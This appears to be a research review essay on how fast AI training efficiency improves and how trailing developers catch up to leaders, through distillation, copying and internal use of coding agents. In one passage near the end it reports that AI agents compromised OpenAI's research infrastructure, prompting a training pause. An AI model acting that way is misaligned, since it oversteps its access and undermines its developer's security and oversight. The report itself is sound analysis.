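Errors in the compute estimates can also distort the trend. The method keeps only the models with the lowest compute, so it is likely to include any model whose compute Epoch AI has badly underestimated. An early run of the analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because of a couple of such errors, which Scher then corrected. Smaller errors presumably remain and are hard to spot.

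The scores may favor newer models. Shah pointed out that tuning for benchmarks and leaked test questions probably affect later models more, so a 2025 model may match a 2023 model's score without being as capable. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. He also notes in his write-up that the index leaned towards tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023.

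They disagreed more about reasoning. Scher considered it an advance in methods like any other, comparable to the Transformer. He also thought the extra compute per answer matters little when the concern is catastrophic misuse, and cited research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that the running costs matter for the hardest tasks that are currently worth paying an AI to do.

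Shah saw the wide spread of results as the main sign that the method is unreliable. The yearly rate ranged from 1.15× to over 19,000×, depending on the score level and which compute estimates Scher included, and some versions that included Grok 4 gave rates in the billions or higher. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any exact number, but that even the low results are mostly above the 3× he used to believe. In the main analysis, eleven of the twelve score levels gave rates above 3×. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up gains.

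### A prediction for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by the same date in 2026, the model that reached 65 with the least training compute would have used about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴.

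Shah forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. That is a fall of about 13×, compared with 20× in the other forecast, so the two differ by less than a factor of two. Shah added that the target would probably overstate catch-up progress, for the reasons above.

The date has passed, but published figures don't show who was closer. Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the index's tests since then, so a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. The ECI is a possible substitute. Epoch AI's page on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp lists an ECI of 144. The model ranked 10th of 142 tracked models at release and now shares 100th place among 242.

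Matching the model has clearly become common. However, the prediction is about the least compute needed to match it, and testing that requires a reliable compute estimate for a small, efficient, recent model. Kimi K2.5, for example, scores higher than DeepSeek's model but took more compute, so it doesn't help establish the minimum.

### Estimates closer to the frontier

Scher's rates include whatever newer models gained from distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which Ho was also the lead author, excludes models it identifies as distilled, because their compute figures omit the teacher model's compute.

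The paper assumes that capability depends on compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires sets of models that differ in compute but not in methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Once k is fixed, each model's capability and compute determine its b.

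Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×, a year. Among the models with the highest b at each date, which are the most efficient but not necessarily the most capable, it fell by about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

The 6× figure comes closest to a direct estimate of frontier gains because it tracks the best models. On the paper's scale, these models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3. Methods would then account for a little over half of frontier progress, and growth in compute for the rest.

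All of this depends on k, which is based on twelve models. The estimate is 4× a year using only the Llama 2 models and 20× using only the Llama 3.1 models. Including statistical error, the range is 1× to 50×. The authors found the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but had no strong reason to discard it.

Scher objects to excluding distilled models when the question is about catching up. He also points out that an appendix to the paper uses much the same line-fitting method as his and reports a median of about 10× a year, with a range from 2× to 400×. As the DistilBERT example showed, it makes sense to count distillation when predicting how fast a capability will spread, but not when predicting how fast the frontier will move.

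The formula also uses the same k for every model, so it can't represent methods that help more at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better methods work only with enough compute, so capabilities would stop improving soon after compute stopped growing. A frontier gain of 6× a year, measured while compute budgets were rising fast, may therefore not continue if budgets level off.

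These results seem to conflict with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance. One reason for the difference is that their frontier starts too low. The top model in their first period is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although the stronger GPT-4 was already available. This makes compute appear to grow nearly 5,000-fold in about two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth in frontier training compute at 5× a year, or 25-fold over two years. If compute grew more slowly than their comparison suggests, methods would account for a larger share of the improvement.

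Frontier gains have probably sped up since the start of the record in Ho's second paper. The dashboard shows the best ECI score rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which Epoch AI compares with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Faster growth in training compute probably didn't cause the difference, so most of it presumably came from better methods. Some of it came from using more compute on each answer, which none of these training-based rates include.

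### The price of using a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast the price of using a model of a given quality falls. It calculates the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the lowest per-token price any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimates how the price of reaching a given score changed over time, including only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

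The price fell by 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, the central estimate was 4.7× a year, but 13 data points are too few to rule out that the price didn't fall at all.

Part of this fall comes from competition and better chips. To adjust for competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. On the science questions, the price of these models fell by about 4.6× a year. To adjust for better chips, they divided that figure by the yearly improvement in hardware, about 1.4×. That left 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×, and the result was almost the same on the mathematics problems.

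This result depends on following only the best-value models. When the team included every open-weight model, the adjusted price on the science questions rose slightly over time. The rate also varied with quality. Before any adjustment, prices on the science questions fell by 31× a year for the highest-scoring group and by 1.7× for the lowest. The cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Zhu's price data, which extend into 2026, show a slower fall of about 2× a year for a given quality.

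None of these figures measures training compute. A developer can use more training compute to reduce a model's running costs, for instance by training a small model for much longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute. Prices can therefore fall even when training gets no more efficient.

### Similar rates for different reasons

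Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the similarity between three well-known estimates is a coincidence. Ho's 2024 paper found a halving every 8 months. Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods gave about 4× a year, which is a halving every 6 months. *The Price of Progress* arrived at about 3× a year, or a halving every 7½ months.

Byrnes thinks the first figure mostly reflects the growing payoff from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction as training runs got bigger, and the third mostly reflects the distillation of ever-better large models into small ones. The second probably involves double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more, and the extra coordination between chips lowers this to 40%. If engineers get it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× gain in efficiency. But an outside analyst has already counted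 the new chips as extra compute, and the company is only as efficient as it was before it bought them.

Amodei's figure is also hard to believe over a long period. At 4× a year, the gain over seven years would be 16,000-fold. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method have given less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes counts better data, longer inputs and engineering for specific hardware separately. Amodei may have meant only the current rate, though, and he can see internal results that outsiders can't.

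Byrnes tests this account on nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2. Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as follows:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning methods
- 2.5× from engineering for the particular setup
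- 8× from better training data

The total saving was measured, but the split between hardware and other gains is a guess. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9× a year, far below Scher's 16×. One likely reason is that GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and methods that help at large scale add little at that level. The period also includes years before distillation and synthetic data became common.

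### Estimates from 2026

Mertens and colleagues also estimated how much methods had improved across all developers. Matching a score from late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023, a gain of roughly 3.5× a year. This estimate covers only the progress that developers shared, not each company's private advantages.

Among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed low score fell 50-fold, or about 7× a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90× a year. Both figures use the same score and period, so the choice of developers alone moves the estimate from one end of the published range to the other. The data don't show whether small developers found real savings or relied more on distillation and on training for the test.

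Tadepalli took a weighted average of four estimates and got about 2.5× a year. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the adjusted price figure from *The Price of Progress* and split the rest equally among Ho's 2024 result, Erdil and Besiroglu's image-classification result, and the scale-independent gain of 2.6× between 2012 and 2023 (only 9% a year). If Byrnes is right that such figures measure different things, the average doesn't describe any one of them.

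Ho's newer estimate, published in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It covers all training compute, including the stages after pre-training. As a cross-check, Ho compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggests 2× to 5× a year.

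Ho acknowledges that at 10× a year, methods would have improved a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems implausible for two models of broadly similar design. Ho also reports fellow researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism of one of Ho's own papers, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the institute's work on the subject up to September 2026, includes no later estimate of the overall rate.

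Informal judgments of catch-up gains in recent models are fairly close, at about 10× a year from Ho, 13× from Shah and 20× from Scher. The three researchers all rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates and have read one another's work, so their judgments aren't independent. Still, around 10× a year is a more reasonable starting point than the older 3×, which covers only pre-training and mostly earlier models. The best available figure for frontier gains is 6× a year, but the true rate could be much higher or lower.

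| Estimate | What it measures | Kind of gain | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | Both, if methods help equally at every scale | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Scher, fitted lines | Least training compute for a given index score, 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including distillation | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2.1–30,000× across score levels |
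| Scher, overall judgment | Training compute for a given capability | Catch-up, including distillation | 20× | 2–200× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Training compute, without distilled models | Frontier, if methods help equally at every scale | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | Training compute, without distilled models | Catch-up, without distillation | 9× | 3–40× |
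| Gundlach and colleagues, price | Price of using a model with a given score, 2024–2025 | Neither directly | 5–10× | 2.4–26× (science and mathematics) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | The same, after removing hardware and competition | Neither directly | About 3× | 1.4–7.9× |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning methods since 2018, after the Transformer | Both | About 1.3× | None given |
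| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Training compute for a given score, averaged over developers | Both, if methods help equally at every scale | About 3.5× | None given |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest runs | Least training compute for a low score | Catch-up | About 7× | About 90× with small developers |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four unlike estimates | Mixed | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
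| Epoch AI | All training compute for a given capability | Catch-up | 10× | 2–50× |

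## When efficiency gains keep the leader ahead and when they do not

A cheaper way to train models helps everyone who trains them, including the company already ahead. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe considered what happens when AI systems need less data to reach a given level of performance. Pilz and colleagues, who credit that paper with many of their ideas, applied the same reasoning to compute.

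### Three budgets and one new capability

Their model has three groups of actors. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as smaller AI companies, can pay for substantial training runs but don't try to advance the frontier. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. The model shows when each group can train an AI system with some "Capability X", which appears once a system's performance passes a certain level.

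Suppose that a model with capability X initially costs $10 billion to train, and that the cost of any given capability falls tenfold a year. Suppose also that the large investor has a fixed budget of $1 billion, the secondary actor $10 million and the individual $10,000.

| Year | Cost of a model with X | Who can train one | Original cost of the best model $1 billion now buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | $1 billion |
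| 1 | $1 billion | The large investor | $10 billion |
| 3 | $10 million | The secondary actor as well | $1 trillion |
| 6 | $10,000 | The individual as well | $1,000 trillion |

The third column shows the access effect and the fourth shows the performance effect. Costs probably won't fall this fast for six years, but a slower fall would only move the dates further apart. The large investor still gets X first, and has something better by the time everyone else gets X. Pilz and colleagues give GPT-4 as a real example of the first step. It was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it had abilities in mathematics and coding that earlier models lacked.

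The claim that the large investor stays ahead also assumes that the new methods work at the largest scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI argued in an essay that DeepSeek's main innovations, including changes to attention and to how a mixture-of-experts network divides its work, should improve even the largest training runs. If so, they also helped companies with large budgets, though many commentators took the model's efficiency as a sign that such budgets would matter less.

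### Where the assumptions fail

Pilz and colleagues made three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, everyone gets efficiency gains at the same time, and developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. All three are false, and in the extended version of their paper they consider what changes without them.

Frontier developers have greatly increased their training budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, roughly 22 times as much as GPT-3 in 2020. Few other developers could increase their spending that quickly, so the leaders' compute advantage grew in addition to any gains from better methods.

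Efficiency gains may even encourage this spending. The Epoch AI essay points out that better methods make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a better model. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given result was falling. This is strong evidence that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have put more money into AI anyway.

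The essay also describes how this could reverse. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper. If demand for AI becomes saturated in the same way, leading developers might use efficiency gains to cut costs instead of training bigger models, which would make it easier for others to catch up.

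Developers also don't have equal access to better methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think methods now spread mainly through employees who change companies, along with leaks and independent rediscovery. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than they cost outside customers.

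These inequalities favor leaders, but distillation helps followers catch up. The net effect depends on whether leaders gain more from their secrets than followers gain from leaders' models, and neither gain is easy to measure.

The assumption that developers have only the capabilities they train themselves does not always hold. Someone can pay to use a leading model through an API, a competitor or government might steal its weights, or its developer might publish them, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. If the weights were published, the individual in the table could use X as soon as a model with it came out, instead of waiting five years longer than the large investor for efficiency gains, as long as they could afford to run the model.

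### Thresholds, ceilings and close contests

The value of a lead also depends on how performance turns into useful abilities. Some abilities appear over a narrow range of performance. For example, language models trained with little compute can't write coherent sentences, and a model that almost writes coherently isn't useful as a chatbot. When an efficiency gain takes the leader past such a *threshold*, the leader is the only developer with the new ability for a while, even if its closest competitor's model performs only slightly worse.

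A *performance ceiling* has the opposite effect. Classifiers could recognize handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a larger budget could add little. The ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice-controlled device responds to only twenty commands and doesn't get any more useful when its speech model learns rare words. Once leaders hit a ceiling, efficiency gains no longer help them but still help others catch up. Leaders may still keep their customers through economies of scale or by building AI into products that people already use.

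Leaders can dominate with a very small advantage in activities where only relative performance matters. For example, a slightly faster trading program can take nearly all the profit from a brief difference in prices, and a slightly better legal argument can win the whole case.

Chess shows that improving an ability can stop being useful for some purposes but not others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A stronger program therefore doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, but it still helps someone entering a competition between chess programs.

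A model that can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon is no less dangerous because a better model exists elsewhere. But a better model does give an active defender an advantage over a hacker, because the two are competing directly. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even when performance has reached a ceiling, large investors could use their extra computing power to run many more copies of a model for defense.

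### How long a follower waits

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Suppose the leader trains a model with B FLOP, which is the least compute that could have produced it at the time. A follower has 1/R as much compute. Each year, catch-up gains divide the compute needed to match the model by r, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor of g. After t years,

compute needed = B ÷ rᵗ

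follower's compute = (B ÷ R) × gᵗ

The follower catches up when these are equal, which happens when (r × g)ᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives

lag in years = ln R ÷ (ln r + ln g)

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10), the lag is:

| Yearly catch-up gain (r) | Follower's compute stays constant (g = 1) | Follower's compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 11 months |
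| 10× | 1 year | 7 months |
| 20× | 9 months | 6 months |

A hundredfold advantage in compute only doubles these times, because the lag depends on the logarithm of R. At the higher rates of catch-up progress, even a very large advantage in spending gives a fairly short lead.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that the follower learns of every improvement immediately, starts training on the first day its budget allows, and finishes instantly. A real training run takes months, which makes the lag longer. If the leader wasted compute on its original run, the lag is shorter. The formula also treats r as constant, although measured catch-up gains vary a lot with the capability level and the size of the training run.

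Secret methods have the same effect as extra compute. If the leader's methods are three times as efficient as everyone else's, R rises from 10 to 30. With a catch-up gain of 3× a year and no growth in the follower's compute, the lag increases from 2.1 years to 3.1.

The formula leaves out the leader's future spending because it covers only one existing capability. That spending does affect how long the follower will take to match the leader's next model. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year while the follower's stays constant. With a catch-up gain of 3× a year, each year's best model takes the follower about a year and a half longer to match than the previous year's did. With a gain of 20× a year, it takes about six months longer. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, the lag stays the same. The leader's growing investment therefore lengthens its lead only when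 it outpaces the growth in followers' budgets.

### The case that cheap models will converge on the best

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that large budgets will eventually provide little advantage. They call models trained on a small, fixed budget "meek". Their argument has four main premises:

1. Compute has diminishing returns. They use a scaling law for prediction error, loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is effective compute. Halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes almost 90 times as much compute.
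2. Everyone benefits from technical progress. Each year, hardware provides 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective, so a fixed budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute.
3. The leaders' spending also grows, by about 3.6× a year. Their effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year.
4. A small difference in loss means a small difference in the capabilities that people care about.

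In the paper's main example, a leading developer and a meek one both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The leader's loss falls faster at first, so a gap opens. Later, the leader has so little avoidable error left that even huge increases in compute barely help, while the meek developer can still improve substantially. The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero. An older scaling law with a smaller exponent puts the peak at about ten years.

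Their premises also imply how long the meek developer would take to match the leader, which gives a very different impression:

| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Time for the meek developer to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 3 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9 years |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 19 years |

Between year 3 and year 10, the meek developer's gap with the leader falls by more than half in loss but triples in time. Growing investment is therefore a good argument against the claim that small developers will soon be able to build whatever the leaders have. It doesn't refute the claim that the gap in loss will shrink, since the paper already includes rapid growth in the leaders' spending.

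The growth can't continue for 20 years, because $110 trillion is about what the world economy produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues also tried a version in which investment growth stops after five years, which made little difference to the loss gap. Stopping the growth would make a large difference to the gap in time, which would stop growing once the leader's budget did.

Developers may not all benefit equally from efficiency gains. The 2.8× figure is Ho's 2024 estimate, and Gundlach's later scaling experiments suggest that better methods helped tiny training runs much less than large ones. If a developer spending $1,000 gets a smaller annual improvement, the gap takes longer to close.

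There is little real-world evidence for convergence. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best score on MMLU-Pro with the best score among models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, and found that the gap had narrowed a lot. But this measures the price of using a model, which is weak evidence of who can train one. Their closest proxy for training compute was parameter count. Among models with similar parameter counts, the gap to the best model seemed constant or growing, though they considered the data inconclusive.

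The argument is stronger for people who only want to run models. The paper assumes that the number of effective parameters someone can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold each year. At that rate, they would soon be able to run the best model, if its owner gave them access.

### Why a small difference in loss can matter

The argument depends mostly on the premise that loss captures what people care about. Loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, and some important skills affect very little of that text. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of arithmetic. Only a small share of words on the internet depend on it, so a model that learns to do arithmetic may barely improve its loss.

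Their own test of how easily an observer could tell two models apart also allows for a meaningful difference. They calculate how many tokens of human text an ideal observer would need to decide, with 95% confidence, which model predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak of the gap, about 30 in year 10, and about 220 in year 20, which is still less than a page. A real reader would need more text, but the models would still be distinguishable.

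*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, finds that whether the meek developer catches up depends on how we measure capability. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the meek developer eventually catches up. If it has no maximum, the meek developer catches up only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The ECI has no maximum and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so on that scale a developer with a fixed budget would fall further behind every year as long as the leader's spending kept growing.

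Two measures can disagree even when they describe the same models. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task with 69 steps. A model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing one with 693 steps. The difference is less than one percentage point per step, but the better model can handle tasks ten times as long. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never notices and corrects them, which real AI agents sometimes do.)

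If the error rate falls in proportion to the avoidable part of the loss, the growth rates in the meek-models paper imply that the leader cuts its error rate tenfold every 5.6 years and the meek developer every 10.9 years. Both approach 100% accuracy on each step, but the leader's advantage in the length of tasks it can complete keeps growing.

How much the gap matters therefore depends on what someone wants the model for. An engineer who checks an AI's work every few hours mainly needs it to be reliable for that long and will eventually find a cheap model good enough, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep paying for the best model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* predicts that capabilities will spread widely in some fields and stay concentrated in others. It also notes that even when a gap eventually closes, it usually grows first and can stay large for a long time.

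A more basic problem is that the original argument uses a scaling law for models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether the law holds for models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, or on data generated by other models. Leading developers now rely heavily on both methods. The case for convergence is convincing for well-defined tasks with a natural limit, including some dangerous ones, but it is weak evidence that large budgets will stop mattering in general.

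### Leaders that use their own models for research

A leading developer can use its newest model internally before anyone else has access to it. If the model speeds up AI research, the developer will find better methods sooner and use them to train a better model, which can speed up research further. Pilz and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, though it was mostly hypothetical when they first wrote the paper in 2023.

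OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers already use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with some independence. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

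The company's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that the median researcher's use had risen further, to $2,400 a day. It also reported that agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents were good at checking on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models.

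It is hard to tell how much faster this makes research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1-workday figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People also had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, but its researchers also had much more computing power than before, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

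The parts of research that agents can't speed up also limit the overall gain. Suppose coding takes up 60% of a project's time and agents make it five times faster. Coding then takes 12% of the original time, but the other 40% hasn't changed, so the whole project goes slightly less than twice as fast. Even with instant coding, it would go only two and a half times as fast. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as others ease. That would favor developers with the most chips, whether or not they have the best agents.

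*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses a review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to O'Shei, the review found that the pace of Anthropic's progress in capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, as measured on the company's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic's staff informally reported that their productivity had increased twelvefold. This gap is about what one would expect if experiments, rather than people's time, were the main constraint, although people also tend to overestimate how much their tools help them. METR's public report leaves out most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the result.

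These figures don't measure whether the leaders are increasing their lead. The Rundown AI, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI's September report has no controlled comparison with competitors. Moonshot's researchers presumably use coding agents too, and can buy access to many of the leading models once they are public. The leader's advantage from using a new model is then limited to the months between first using it internally and releasing it. If the leader never releases its best research model, the advantage could last much longer.

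Suppose AI assistance allows the leader's secret methods to improve 20-fold a year, while the methods available to everyone else improve tenfold. The leader's efficiency advantage then doubles each year. By the formula above, each doubling adds about three and a half months to the lag of a follower whose compute stays constant. The added lag is substantial if this continues for several years, but it disappears if the methods leak.

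A lead can also grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose a follower gets the same boost from AI research assistants as the leader, but always six months later. The follower remains six months behind, but if the pace of progress has doubled, six months covers twice as much progress, so the leader's models are further ahead than before.

Leaders may also be the first to run into problems that slow them down. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it improved security. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has since called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. A pause like this would shorten the lead unless followers also slowed down.

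Restricting one model doesn't necessarily leave a company's chips idle, though. In August, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on Astra, then its most capable model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but researchers redirected about 85% of the freed computing power to other models.

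## How trailing developers catch up: replication and distillation

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), combined. Companies that can't outspend the leaders have to get more capability out of each computing operation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways to do this: developing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models to help train their own.

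Each of these narrows the gap only if it saves the follower more compute than it saves the leaders.

### Developing better methods

A shortage of chips can make followers more willing to try risky ideas, while a leader has more to lose if one fails in a much larger training run. DeepSeek, for example, invented MLA, a form of attention that reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute.

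Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a more recent case. The company said that changes to the model's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. How much this helped Moonshot catch up depends on how much the leaders improved over the same period. If the leaders doubled their efficiency, Moonshot improved only 1.25 times as much as they did, and it would need about ten such relative gains to make up for having a tenth of their compute.

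Leaders have advantages of their own. Most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas, and test them at the scale where they will be used. As the Transformer experiments showed, some of the most valuable methods also save more compute in larger runs. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice as much.

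Leading developers also have the stronger record of innovation. Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Both companies had huge amounts of compute, though they may not have needed it to come up with these ideas. Epoch AI concludes that leaders probably innovate faster than followers, if anything.

Some ideas come from researchers outside both the leading and trailing developers. For example, one design change in Kimi K3 builds on Gated Delta Networks, which academics introduced in late 2024. Anyone can use a published method, so it gives a trailing developer an advantage only if leading developers are slow to adopt it.

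### Copying the leaders' methods

A follower can save a lot of compute by skipping the leader's failed experiments. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 80 for experiments and 20 for its final training run. A follower that has 10 units and already knows exactly what to do might need only 2 for experiments, leaving 8 for its final run. The leader would have ten times as much compute overall, but only two and a half times as much for the final run.

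Besides hiring the leaders' researchers, followers can pick up ideas from informal conversations and work backwards from what the leaders publish. Knowing that a method works also makes it easier to justify spending heavily on it.

A small academic team came close to matching the performance of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew some high-level features of the design, but not the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the training techniques. It published its own system, RoseTTAFold, about seven months after DeepMind presented its results and on the same day that DeepMind published the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted structures match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute, but nobody knows how much more the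 team would have needed to match AlphaFold 2.

Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several other companies had their own within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI reports hearing by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lags were longer.

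R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. The tenfold difference therefore comes mostly from the underlying models, and is very weak evidence of how much compute it takes to reproduce the reasoning method or how much copying saves.

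It is also unclear how much of R1 came from copying a method and how much from distilling OpenAI's model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its restrictions to obtain o1's hidden reasoning. But Beren (2026) points out in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that DeepSeek also trained a version with reinforcement learning alone, without adding examples of reasoning. This was less efficient and the result was a bit odd, but it worked. DeepSeek could therefore build a reasoning model without OpenAI's outputs, whether or not it used them in R1.

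Limits on copying keep real followers far from the ideal case above. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't skip most of the search. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Economists' estimates of how companies benefit from one another's research also suggest a modest effect. In one study, when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rose by 2–3%. That effect is hard to translate into compute, but it looks too small to offset a tenfold shortage.

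Leaders also copy followers. They read academic papers, hire from smaller laboratories and can study any open-weight model in detail. Chinese developers may benefit more from sharing than American ones, because they publish more and build directly on one another's work, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have access to whatever Chinese developers publish.

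Even so, aiming only to catch up seems to save money. In Lambert and Brand's podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert recalls a Moonshot engineer saying it helps not to be pushing the frontier. The saving is hard to measure because no company publishes a full account of its failed experiments.

### Three forms of distillation

Distillation favors trailing developers more than invention or copying does, because only a developer that is behind has a better model to learn from. The term covers several techniques, and outside customers of a closed model can use only some of them.

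The original technique, from 2015, trains a student model to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model doesn't directly choose the next token. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary training, the student learns only from the token that actually came next:

ordinary loss = −log q(actual next token)

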